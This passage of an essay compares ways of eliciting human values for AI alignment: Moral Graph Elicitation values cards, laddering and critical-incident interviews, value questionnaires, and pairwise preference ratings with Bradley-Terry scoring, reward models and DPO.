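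*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) tests a different method. Participants play a role-playing game that presents moral dilemmas, in this case about privacy. A language model helps write a moral profile of each player, and the researchers judge the profile by how well it predicts the player's decisions in new scenarios. The MGE trial had no prediction test. No one went through the interview twice either, so we don't know whether Tom would get the same card a month later.

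### Do the cards generalise, or are they generic?

A chatbot will face many situations that no interview has covered, so MGE's designers wanted cards that would apply beyond the message that prompted them. To test this, they showed each participant six cards drawn from all three scenarios and asked which would be wise to apply in the participant's own scenario. People chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise. If each card had suited only the scenario it came from, people would have chosen cards from their own scenario more often.

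Generic cards would produce the same result. A card about listening carefully would suit the girl, the parent and perhaps the person asking about weapons, but it would barely help ChatGPT respond to any of them.

Both readings are hard to establish because of how the software selected the six cards. It took the 12 cards that people had chosen most often when shown them and the 12 newest, ranked these 24 by how closely they resembled the participant's own card, and showed the top six. If Tom's card was about finding mentors, he was likely to see a parenting card only if it was about something similar. He would rarely have seen cards that made sense only in an argument about homework. The equal percentages therefore show that cards resembling a person's own appeal to them about equally whichever scenario they come from, but not how well a typical card from one scenario works in another.

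Participants passed over more than 60% of the cards they saw, so they weren't just approving everything. But six cards that all resemble Tom's probably resemble one another too, so he may have picked two and skipped the others because they repeated the same idea.

The number of distinct values suggests that the cards weren't generic. If they had been mostly platitudes, they should have merged into far fewer than 85. But the designers wanted the cards to have broad appeal, which is easier to achieve with vague wording. The Meaning Alignment Institute says the language model that writes the cards words them in a way that makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same card. Klingefjord and colleagues list being able to tune how specific the cards are as an advantage.

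The collection probably contains both kinds of card. A card about helping the girl find someone with more life experience fits the church reply better than the clinic reply, so it can guide a chatbot. A card about being compassionate might fit both equally well. Researchers could measure this directly by having people score many replies against each card. A card is generic if all competent replies score about the same against it, no matter how many scenarios people think it suits.

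Klingefjord and colleagues offer further evidence of generalisation. They had GPT-4 select cards from the trial and use them to compose its replies in a new conversation about a child who doesn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin. The cards proved usable on a subject that none of the three messages had raised. For contrast, they show a similar conversation in which Claude 2.1 picks principles from Anthropic's constitution. Because that conversation used a different model, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the cards.

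### Since the trial

In October 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a run with 100 messages and participants from around the world, and estimated that recruitment and computing would cost $50,000. According to the 2024 paper, its researchers were already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. No results from either project have come to light, nor has any independent replication or use of the interview outside the United States. The institute's later posts cover other work, such as AI intermediaries for markets and the character of AI models. When Edelman and colleagues described MGE in December 2025, they still relied on the 2023 trial, and they listed whether MGE can scale to larger and more diverse populations as an open question.

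A new trial might turn out quite differently. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4 and would probably ask better questions, but they could also write more persuasive cards. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know how well the interview works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The interview relies on people telling a chatbot personal stories about subjects like abortion, which may be much harder where such stories could get them into trouble.

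## Interview methods from psychology and market research

MGE has had one substantial trial, but psychologists and market researchers have interviewed people about what matters to them for decades and have written a good deal about how such interviews go wrong. Two of their techniques closely resemble parts of the MGE interview. In laddering, the interviewer keeps asking why something matters. In the critical incident technique, the interviewer asks about particular events in the person's past.

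### Laddering

Laddering began in clinical psychology with Dennis Hinkle's 1965 dissertation (Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory*, 2006). Market researchers later adapted it to find out why people prefer one product to another. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) gives detailed instructions that researchers still follow.

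Their theory is that a product's attributes matter to buyers because of their consequences, and the consequences matter because of the buyers' values. The interviewer can start by naming three products and asking how two of them are alike and different from the third. The respondent says which side of that difference she prefers. The interviewer then asks "Why is that important to you?" about each answer in turn until she can go no further. One woman in a study of salty snacks produced this ladder:

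flavoured chip → strong taste → eat less → don't get fat → better figure → self-esteem

The first two steps are attributes, the next three are consequences, and the last is a value. She prefers a strong taste because it leads her to eat less, a reason that would be hard to guess from her shopping receipts.

People often get stuck in these interviews, and some ways of helping them are similar to MGE's. One respondent drank wine coolers at parties but couldn't explain the benefit of having less alcohol around friends. When the interviewer asked about the last such party, the respondent recalled wanting to avoid getting drunk, looking foolish and losing future invitations. The respondent turned out to care about being part of the group. The MGE chatbot uses much the same technique when it asks for a story.

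Another probe asks what other people might feel, which resembles MGE's question about role models. A respondent who couldn't explain drinking coolers at friends' houses suggested that the friends served them to impress guests, probably for their own self-esteem. Reynolds and Gutman record this as an ordinary ladder ending in self-esteem, though it is only a guess about the friends' motives.

A laddering interview typically takes 60 to 75 minutes. About three quarters of respondents give two or three ladders, and the rest can't get beyond one. The interviewer needs to be skilled, because repeatedly asking "why" can produce reasons that played no part in the choice. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues report a common criticism that people look for arguments to justify their behaviour. Respondents who know little about a product may also make up links because the interviewer seems to want them.

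Reynolds and Gutman were also cautious, because some researchers had compared the elements of people's ladders with their preferences between pairs of brands. People weren't particularly good at recognising which of their own criteria best separated the brands they liked from those they didn't. So an interview could draw out the right criteria and the respondent could still be wrong about which matter most. A values card has a similar limitation, since it lists what Tom attends to without any evidence of how much each item affects his choices.

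Laddering also works on subjects other than snacks. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, a study plan from 2026, uses it to ask why people do or don't use AI to review code. Stojnov and colleagues used it in 1997 to study how Serbs saw war and peace, according to an online encyclopaedia entry from PCP-Net. They found that their participants saw being slaughtered as the only alternative to war, and the ladders led up to ideas such as being yourself instead of losing your being. An MGE interviewer might have turned that into a sympathetic card about staying true to yourself. The ladder also records the belief about slaughter, which probably explains more of the support for war.

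### From ladders to a map

To combine many people's ladders, researchers first give the same code to answers that mean roughly the same thing. Reynolds and Gutman demonstrate this with 67 hypothetical ladders about wine coolers, whose answers they reduce to 23 codes. They code "not too drunk", "not too tired" and "don't say dumb things" as "avoid negatives of alcohol". Codes need to be broad enough to get enough mentions to show up in the results, but not so broad that the answers lose their meaning. The same trade-off applies when MGE's software determines whether two cards record the same value.

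The researchers then build an implication matrix, a table of how often each code leads to every other code. A link is direct if one answer comes immediately after the other, and indirect if other answers come between them. The entry for carbonation and thirst-quenching is 4.06, meaning four direct links and six indirect ones.

Finally, they choose a cut-off and draw the links that reach it, usually three to five mentions in a sample of 50 or 60 people. The drawing is called a hierarchical value map. With a cut-off of four, the first chain in the wine cooler example looks like this:

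| Link | Direct mentions |
|---|---|
| Carbonation → refreshing | 10 |
| Refreshing → thirst-quenching | 10 |
| Thirst-quenching → reward | 14 |
| Reward → impress others | 11 |
| Impress others → belonging | 10 |

None of the 67 ladders contains both carbonation and belonging, although every link in the chain is well supported and together the links seem to show that people like fizzy drinks because they want to belong. Of the ladders that include carbonation and reach a value, six end in accomplishment and four in self-esteem. The chain appears because some people supplied its lower half and others its upper half. Reynolds and Gutman acknowledge that this can happen, and point out that crispness sits below self-esteem on the map although no respondent connected the two. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues advise interviewing people who are similar to each other, which should make such chains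 less misleading but can't rule them out.

The researcher's choices also affect the map. Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, analysed laddering interviews with 31 Ugandan banana farmers about where they get planting material. The results changed when the researchers grouped the answers more broadly, and again when they counted each farmer once per link instead of counting every mention. Software packages differ in how they count, and researchers have no agreed rule for choosing the cut-off.

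Kilwinger and van Dam also warn against reading too much into what people leave out. Suppose one group of farmers says that using less pesticide saves money and protects their health, while another group mentions only the money. The second group may care less about health, or they may not know that pesticides are harmful, or they may farm organically and never think about pesticides. Values interviews have the same problem with people like Carla, who is so used to being vulnerable with friends that she might not mention it.

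A more basic dispute is whether ladders have a top. *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data* (van Rekom and Wierenga, 2007) found in two sets of data that people who say A is a means to B are also likely to say B is a means to A. For example, fitting in might make a person more confident, and confidence might help him fit in. Whether his ladder ends in belonging or self-esteem would then depend on where the interviewer stopped asking.

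*A hard look at hard laddering* (Phillips and Reynolds, 2009) reviewed the conflicting studies, reclassified some of the codes, and concluded that the conflict came from breaking laddering's basic assumptions. That may be right, but Reynolds helped develop the method, and if reclassifying codes can change the answer, some of the hierarchy comes from the coders. The conflict also matters for MGE, which excludes anything merely instrumental from its definition of a value. If means and ends often lead to each other, an interviewer can't tell which is which from the order they come up in.

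### Free interviews and fixed questionnaires

Market researchers call the free interview "soft laddering". According to CGIAR's *User guide to means end chain analysis*, a study needs about 40 of these interviews. In "hard laddering", people fill in a structured questionnaire, which is cheaper, can handle larger samples and leaves no room for an interviewer to improvise. But it captures fewer of people's own categories, whereas in a free interview farmers may bring up motives the researchers would not have thought of.

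Laddering interviews and questionnaires don't produce the same ladders. In *A comparison of three laddering techniques*, Russell, Busson and colleagues (2004) asked mothers how they choose breakfast for their children. They interviewed 49 mothers, gave 46 a paper questionnaire and had 45 answer on a computer. The questionnaires produced more ladders when the researchers left values out of the count, while the interviews produced more links between levels. Russell and colleagues think this is because the mothers had to recall their reasons in an interview but only had to recognise them on a questionnaire.

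The mothers mentioned similar things in all three groups, so the format mostly affected how they connected their reasons. The choice of format therefore matters less for listing what people care about than for learning which considerations serve others. The free interviews were not clearly better than the other formats. Their value map was hard to interpret, and Russell and colleagues question whether interviews are the right choice when the aim is a succinct picture of a complex decision.

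### The critical incident technique

While working for the US Air Force during the Second World War, the psychologist John Flanagan studied why some trainee pilots succeeded and others failed. He asked trainees and supervisors to report significant events, then looked for the behaviour that separated good performance from bad. He later set out the method for general use in *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954). *Using the Critical Incident Technique to explore situational emotional labor*, a 2025 article on sport psychology, quotes his definition of a critical incident, which must relate to an important aspect of the work and include behaviour that is "outstandingly effective or ineffective" in the situation.

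The event need not be dramatic. *Ambulance professionals' adaptations in prehospital services* counts any episode as an incident if it triggers an action that significantly affects the outcome, whether or not the patient is in danger. The researcher decides on an aim, plans what kinds of incident to collect, collects and analyses them, and reports the results.

Interviewers have good reasons to ask about a specific incident rather than for a general statement. If you ask Tom whether he is a supportive brother, he can answer from his idea of himself. If you ask about the evening his sister came to him for advice, he has to say what she told him, what he noticed and what he did next. The details help him remember, and they give the interviewer something to ask about. *Application of the critical incident technique*, a case study with Irish hospital workers, concludes that the method helped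 prompt clearer memories of what came before and after particular events. It also notes that the workers had recently taken part in improvement work, which may have made the events easier to recall.

*Factors That Motivate Provider Switching*, a study of patients who changed healthcare providers, adds that open questions about incidents don't force people into the researcher's framework. It cites earlier work showing that the technique finds stable categories across respondents, though this doesn't mean that any particular memory is accurate.

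*Healthcare managers' experiences of technostress*, a Swedish study, lists the main weaknesses of interviews about past events. People forget old events or remember them wrongly, and they may keep quiet about anything that makes them look bad. The managers also tended to say "one" when they meant "I", as Swedish speakers commonly do, so the interviewers had to ask what each manager had done personally. A values interviewer should listen for the same thing, because a statement like "One should be there for family" is a rule, even in the middle of a story.

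Two features of Flanagan's original method would improve values interviews. He collected failures as well as successes, whereas the MGE chatbot asks for a time when the person lived by a value. He also used supervisors' reports, which could describe behaviour that a trainee hadn't noticed or didn't want to mention. A values interviewer could similarly ask Tom's sister about that evening, since she might remember it differently.

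### Schwartz's values

Most research on personal values uses questionnaires instead of interviews, and the best-known ones come from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Perception of Other's Musical Preferences Based on Their Personal Values*, a 2023 study plan, explains that his theory groups specific values by the motivation behind them. The ten broad types are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring types, such as conformity and tradition, tend to go together, while opposite types, such as security and stimulation, tend to conflict.

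In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate how important each of several dozen values is as a guiding principle in their lives. The later Portrait Values Questionnaire is less abstract. People read short descriptions of others, such as someone who thinks it important to live in secure surroundings, and rate how much each person is like them.

These questionnaires measure priorities. Everyone answers the same questions, so researchers can compare thousands of people across countries and easily repeat the measurement. Values interviews have no comparable measure. A card records that Tom cares about mentors, but not whether he cares about them more than he cares about independence, or more than his neighbour does.

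The questionnaires don't record what a person means by a value. The three people with different honesty cards could all give the highest rating to "honest", an item the Schwartz Value Survey lists under benevolence. The survey's questions are also about life in general, so it can't show that someone looks for security when choosing a school and for adventure when choosing a holiday. A high average score for benevolence would be almost no help to a developer deciding how a chatbot should answer the girl considering an abortion.

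### How well coders agree

Researchers can also look for Schwartz's values in interviews, but they have to interpret what people say, and they often disagree. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, had six experts read 12 interviews, each about two hours long, in which people in China discussed their hopes, anxieties and family life. The experts marked the most prominent of 58 specific values, and the researchers sorted these into the ten types to find the top three for each interview.

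Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.389. When the researchers compared each expert with the other five, the average overlap score was 58%. For two lists of three values, that means a little under two in common.

Some of this disagreement comes from the task, since two experts might see the same five values in an interview but pick a different three as the most prominent. But the experts had two hours of material for each person and a fixed list of values, while a values interviewer has a few minutes and no list.

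Kostina and colleagues gave the same transcripts to four language models. The best, a version of Qwen, scored 56.6% against the experts' combined answer, nearly as high as the individual experts. Two others scored 50% to 52%, and a small DeepSeek model scored 25%. The models did worse at ranking the values. Qwen's answers were also more consistent across differently worded prompts, with an alpha of 0.548, than the experts' answers were with one another. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, and Kostina and colleagues suggest that the consistency partly reflects overconfidence.

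All four models found Security far more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues say the models may have detected something the experts missed, or may be biased by their training. Combining three models by majority vote raised the overlap score by nearly 10 points because the models' separate mistakes partly cancelled out, but voting can't remove a mistake that all of them make. If models also tend to read a wish for safety into whatever people tell them, a thousand AI-written summaries would make the public look more cautious than it is.

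The study was small and used open models that the researchers could run on their own servers. Stronger models may well do better. The experts also disagreed often, which makes them an uncertain standard.

Some researchers don't measure agreement between coders. For *Charting the Moral Universe*, Prock, Bertini and Correll (2026) interviewed 20 experienced makers and teachers of data visualisations for an hour each. They asked what makes a good chart. Much as Flanagan might have, they also asked for examples of projects that fell short of the person's moral standards and of dilemmas the person had faced. They drew 68 values from the interviews. After comparing notes on the first six transcripts, they had one person code each of the other 14. They argue that agreement statistics don't really suit their purpose of showing the variety of people's concerns.

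That is reasonable for an exploratory study. But this study drew 68 values from 20 people, while the MGE trial drew 85 from about 500. Experts talking for an hour will say more, but the difference also suggests that the number of values depends heavily on how finely someone divides them.

### Interviews on a very large scale

Anthropic first tried its chatbot interviewer on 1,250 professionals, then invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part in December 2025. *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports interviews with 80,508 people from 159 countries, in 70 languages. The chatbot conducted these interviews in a week. A human interviewer working full time would need about 40 years to conduct 80,000 one-hour interviews. The chatbot's interviews were shorter, with an expected length of 10 to 15 minutes, according to a transcript in *anthropic research subject #80,508*, a participant's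 blog post.

The chatbot asked a fixed list of questions and wrote its own follow-ups. It asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways contrary to their vision or values. When they talked about productivity, it asked what they hoped productivity would make possible, which is a short version of laddering. Some people who first mentioned automating their email went on to talk about time with their families.

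Claude then sorted each person's main wish into a single category, and the largest was "professional excellence", at 18.8%. People could have several worries, and the most common was unreliability, at 26.7%.

This is strong evidence that a chatbot can hold open-ended conversations with very many people. The difficulty of doing so had been one of the main practical objections to interviews. It is much weaker evidence about what the public values. The participants were active Claude users who chose to take part, and Anthropic acknowledges that they had already found AI useful enough to keep using it. The chatbot also asked about hopes before fears, which may have encouraged people to dwell on the positive.

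The answers also differ in kind from those MGE collects. "More time with my family" is a goal, and it doesn't show what the person looks for during that time or what she would notice if it was going badly. Claude also put each person's wish into a single category, so someone who wants to work faster so he can cook with his mother could count as wanting either professional excellence or free time, depending on how Claude interpreted his answer.

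### What values interviews add

Nearly everything the MGE chatbot does has a precedent in these methods. It asks what good lies behind a rule, as a laddering interviewer would, and it asks for a story, as Flanagan did. It also merges similar cards, much as researchers group similar answers when they code interview responses.

The focus on attention is new, and it changes the direction of the interview. Laddering moves from the particular to the general, so the interview with the party guest ends at belonging. A values interviewer would then ask what he pays attention to when he is trying to be part of a group. He might say that he looks for people standing on their own, or for signs that he has been talking too long. Many people want to belong, but these details describe how he goes about it, and a chatbot could use them to advise someone who is nervous about a party.

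The other addition is a card that the participant can correct. A laddering interviewer may repeat an answer back to check its meaning, but researchers code the answers after the interview. The respondent never learns that "don't say dumb things" became "avoid negatives of alcohol", or that the map linked her reasons to another respondent's. In MGE, Tom sees the card's wording and can change it before anyone else uses it.

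His approval doesn't replace a second coder, though, because he can't see how the software sorted everyone else's cards. Reynolds and Gutman recommend having several people code the same answers and checking how well they agree. MGE's designers could do this easily by having people and several models match the same set of cards independently, then publishing how often they agree.

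## The case for pairwise preference ratings

The MGE chatbot and the laddering interviewer depend on people being able to say what matters to them. Pairwise preference rating requires only a choice, which is usually quicker to give and easier to use to train an AI model.

### Easier to recognise than to explain

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot and pick the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the robot to do a backflip, although a good backflip is very hard to define with a formula.

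Comparisons also work for harder judgements. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed legal documents that an AI model had written at three levels of quality. On some tasks they compared pairs of documents, and on others they scored each document against a rubric, a list of criteria written by legal experts. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes and the median rubric score 4.73 minutes. The comparisons favoured the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubric scores. This modest advantage grew when the researchers pooled the judgements on each task. The pooled comparisons put the three levels in nearly the right order (an average correlation of 0.908, where 1 is perfect), while the pooled rubric scores did much worse (0.150).

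Yang and colleagues suggest that people may be better at telling two things apart than at scoring one, or that lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance. But the better documents also tended to be longer. The researchers had lawyers judge pairs in which the worse document was longer, then estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Some of that association may be legitimate, since a thorough legal analysis takes space. The lawyers may also have been quick partly because it is easy to see which document is longer.

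In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts agreed with one another more on all five dimensions of quality when they compared two paintings than when they scored one at a time. Comparisons don't always save time, though. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time saving among eight people judging captions, because each rating took only about ten seconds and a comparison meant reading twice as much.

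Raters also don't need to know why they prefer one reply to another. The laddering studies found that people were poor at recognising which of their own criteria separated the brands they liked from the rest, and in experiments on choice blindness some people have defended choices they never made. If Tom is wrong about why he prefers the church reply, his explanation will mislead an interviewer, but his vote will still record which reply he prefers.

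Finally, comparisons can cover more cases. The median MGE participant spent 15 minutes on a single message to ChatGPT. If a comparison took Tom as long as it took the lawyers, he could judge replies to seven different messages in that time, and the company would see which replies he prefers for a worried parent as well as for the girl.

### Choices as evidence

The idea of learning what people want from what they choose comes from economics. In revealed preference theory, a shopper who buys apples when she could have bought oranges reveals that she prefers apples. If her choices are consistent enough, an economist can summarise them in a utility function, which scores the options so that the one she picks always has the highest score. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* traces both RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization to this theory. Part of the theory's appeal is that the economist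 doesn't have to judge the shopper's reasons. Likewise, a company that counts Tom's vote doesn't have to decide whether his faith is a good reason for it.

A common objection is that choices mean nothing unless we know what the person believed. Someone who unknowingly drinks poison doesn't reveal a preference for it. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists have to consider a person's mind when they describe the options she was choosing between, but argues that they can still treat her preferences as patterns in her behaviour. Similarly, a company would need to know that Tom understood both replies, but it wouldn't need to know about the rest of his life.

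Tom's vote is still weaker evidence than a purchase, because he doesn't have to live with the reply he picks. The argument from economics therefore supports ratings only by analogy.

### From votes to scores

To turn votes into scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every reply has a score, r, and that the gap between two scores determines how often a person prefers one reply to the other:

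P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being picked. Suppose Tom compares the church reply with the clinic reply many times and picks the church reply 75% of the time. The odds are three to one, and the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 3, or about 1.10. As a check, 1 / (1 + exp(−1.10)) is about 75%.

The scores also predict comparisons that Tom hasn't made. If he prefers the clinic reply to a flat refusal 75% of the time, the refusal scores another 1.10 lower. The church reply then scores 2.20 higher than the refusal, so Tom should prefer it 90% of the time. If he prefers it only 60% of the time, a single score per reply doesn't describe his preferences well.

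Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the scores of all the replies to one message doesn't change any prediction. A reply to the girl that scores 5 is therefore not necessarily better than a reply to the parent that scores 3.

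A score gap shows how consistently Tom chooses, which may have little to do with how much he cares. If he always picks the reply without a spelling mistake, the model will score that reply far higher, even if he hardly minds the mistake. Careless clicks make gaps look smaller. To allow for them, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. On that assumption, Tom's 75% would imply a gap of ln 3.5, or about 1.25.

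### From scores to a trained chatbot

Nobody can rate every possible reply, so developers train a reward model to predict the scores. They often start with a copy of the language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. For each rated pair, the reward model scores both replies, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the rater would prefer the reply they chose. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty.

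If Tom picks the church reply three times out of four, the average penalty depends on the predicted gap like this:

| Predicted score gap | Implied chance of picking the church reply | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.65 |

The penalty is smallest when the gap is 1.10, which matches Tom's votes. It is larger when the reward model predicts his choice with too much or too little confidence.

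The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly, with a separate penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it was trained on.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. They start from a known result, a formula for the language model that best balances high scores against drift. This ideal model multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(r/β), where β sets the strength of the drift penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The formula also works in reverse, so the score of a reply is

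r = β × ln(new probability / original probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every reply to a given message, so it cancels when you subtract one score from another. Developers can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the model directly on the votes. If the original model was equally likely to write either of Tom's replies, and β is 1, a score gap of 1.10 makes the church reply three times as likely as the clinic reply. With a weaker drift penalty, β = 0.5, the church reply becomes nine times as likely.

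In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) worked at least as well as standard RLHF. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes DPO as the foundation of modern preference alignment methods, although *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two approaches are equivalent only under certain conditions. Whether or not they are equivalent, a company that already has many preference votes can start training on them now.

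### What a ranking leaves out

Edelman and colleagues object that preferences mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. They give the example of someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships. Her ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others.

They also object that a ranking leaves out people's reasons. A person may look after her health to be there for her children, or value honesty because it makes trust possible, but a ranking shows only what she put first. This matters most when people disagree. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, they seem to have different tastes. The groups might have persuaded each other with arguments about finding the truth or protecting people's dignity, but the rankings don't include those arguments.

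Their third objection is that the possible comparisons are endless, so someone has to choose which ones to ask for. To find out whether Tom values integrity, you might ask him to choose between telling the truth and being kind, or ask whether he would keep a promise under pressure. But you would pick those questions only if you already had some idea of what integrity is. Edelman and colleagues conclude that anyone who elicits preferences well is relying on a theory of value without admitting it. They would rather state the theory openly, using thick models of value. Like a grammar, these models have rules for what can count as a value, but they don't prescribe which values people should hold.

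*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with some of the same authors, makes a broader criticism. It calls preference a "thin" concept because it says that one option is better without saying whether it is kinder, funnier or more honest. The paper suggests modelling a decision in three stages, of which a comparison records only the last: a person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against one another, and then decides.

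Sometimes people can't weigh two options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. You could test this by adding a small pay rise to one option. If she had found the two exactly equal, she should now prefer the one with the pay rise. If she still can't choose, no pair of scores describes her preferences. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, but left those pairs out of the training data. Leaving them out hardly matters when the subject is backflips, but when it is abortion, it could remove the cases a developer most needs to understand.

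Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality. They don't think such scores will carry over to every situation a general-purpose assistant might face.

### Can better comparisons answer the critics?

The objection about impulse and addiction is weaker against ratings than against data on what people click or watch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters in RLHF usually judge how well a reply meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than what they want for themselves. A compulsive gambler can recognise bad advice about gambling. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the standard should be the target of alignment and that the ratings are only evidence about it. A defender of ratings can accept that, because developers still need the evidence.

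Researchers can also try to correct people's preferences, for example by leaving out choices made under the influence of addiction or by estimating what people would choose if they knew more. Edelman and colleagues reply that these corrections bring in outside values, because someone has to decide what counts as fully informed. This is true in principle, but many corrections are uncontroversial. Almost everyone would agree that Tom should know if the girl's parents are likely to throw her out.

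Information helps less when a person's values change. Someone may adapt to oppressive circumstances or deliberately take up a new way of life, and more facts won't show whether her earlier or later preferences should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some of their preferences while using AI, so a system could satisfy its users by changing what they want. This is a serious problem for ratings, but it can also affect interviews conducted by a chatbot.

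When preference ratings lack reasons, a simpler remedy is to ask raters for them. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people compare two replies, mark whether each leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs, and explain their judgement in their own words. Developers can then give these notes to an AI judge or use them to train a reward model.

The reasons raters write down may not be their real ones, though. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify raters' explanations of their choices. It found that 90.1% mentioned qualities like helpfulness or correctness and only 5.9% mentioned style, and attributed this to instructions telling raters to focus on substance. That may be right, but a rater swayed by length can easily write that the longer reply was more complete.

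It is also unclear how much reasons improve training. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three people compared the behaviour of trained agents without knowing how each one was trained. Adding reasons to plain preference data raised how often they preferred the result from 33.1% to 65.4% in one setting and from 23.1% to 66.6% in another. But when the researchers added regularisation, a standard way to stop a model from fitting its data too closely, the agents did about as well without reasons as with them (68.3% against 67.2%, and 81.8% against 80.0%). Even if reasons don't improve training, they may be worth collecting so that people can check them.

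The third objection, that choosing comparisons requires a theory, is partly right. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines algorithms that use a person's earlier answers to choose the most informative next comparison. In one comparison from a study of kidney allocation, patient A has three elderly dependants and has waited five years, while patient B has no dependants, has waited one year and works more hours a week. An algorithm can choose which patients to compare next, but a researcher had to decide that dependants and working hours might matter, and how a person might combine them. When Keswani and colleagues simulated people who made decisions very differently from how the algorithm assumed, the questions it chose did no better than random ones.

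Still, a list of features that might matter is a much smaller assumption than a theory of what values are, which values interviews depend on. The MGE chatbot, for example, can ask what good lies behind a rule even if the participant thinks the rule is simply binding. To their credit, Edelman and colleagues are open about taking a stance, but taking one means they can't object to ratings just for depending on assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model also makes predictions, such as the 90% in Tom's case, that a few more votes could prove wrong.

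### Recovering a rater's priorities

If a developer has a list of criteria, comparisons can help show how much each one matters to a person. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this is necessary with two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria and each answer meets a different two, so which answer wins depends on how the criteria are weighted. If A's criteria carry 70% of the weight, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and if B's carry 70%, B wins by the same margin.

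Values cards have the same gap because they don't rank what they list. A chatbot can't use Tom's card to choose a reply when the most supportive one is also the pushiest.

A few comparisons can narrow down how much weight a person gives each value. Suppose Tom scores replies for helpfulness and truthfulness, then picks one that is a point more truthful but a point less helpful than the alternative. Truthfulness must carry more weight for him. If he next picks a reply that is a point more helpful but half a point less truthful, truthfulness must carry less than twice the weight of helpfulness. The ratio of truthfulness's weight to helpfulness's is therefore between one and two. But if he then gives up a point of truthfulness for a point of helpfulness, no single set of weights fits all three choices.

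Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 raters from an existing dataset, who had scored pairs of replies on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also said which reply was better overall. They used up to four comparisons per rater in which the criteria conflicted. For 78 of the raters, at least one set of weights fitted their votes, and for the other two, none did. This is limited support for the method, because 14 of the 78 had supplied no votes that could narrow the weights, and four votes or fewer are easy to fit. With up to eight comparisons per rater, the number whose votes no weights fitted rose to four.

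Predicting new choices is a harder test. The weights gave predictions for 110 later comparisons that the criteria alone had left open. In 106 of these, the rater had preferred one reply, and the weights predicted the wrong one 16 times, an error rate of 15.1%. When one reply was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so that weights weren't needed, the error rate was only 0.7%. So a handful of votes can reveal some of a person's priorities, but far from all of them. Pan and colleagues' method also assumes that enough of one good can always make up for a lack of another, so someone who would reject any harmful reply, however helpful, needs a different kind of rule.

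People also apply the same criteria differently. When Pan and colleagues replaced each rater's own scores with the average of three other people's, disagreement with the rater's overall choice rose from 0.6% to 28.8% in the 2,707 comparisons they could match. In all of these comparisons, one reply was at least as good as the other on every criterion, so differences in how people weighted the criteria couldn't explain the increase. The raters disagreed about which replies were more helpful or truthful. A developer who knows how much Tom cares about truthfulness may still need his votes to learn which replies he considers truthful.

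But the votes can't supply criteria that nobody has listed. If the rubric covers only helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, Tom's wish for the girl to have an older person to talk to will show up as a slightly odd weight on one of them, or as an error. An interview could add that criterion to the list, and further comparisons could then show how much he would give up for it.

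## The case for deliberation before judgement

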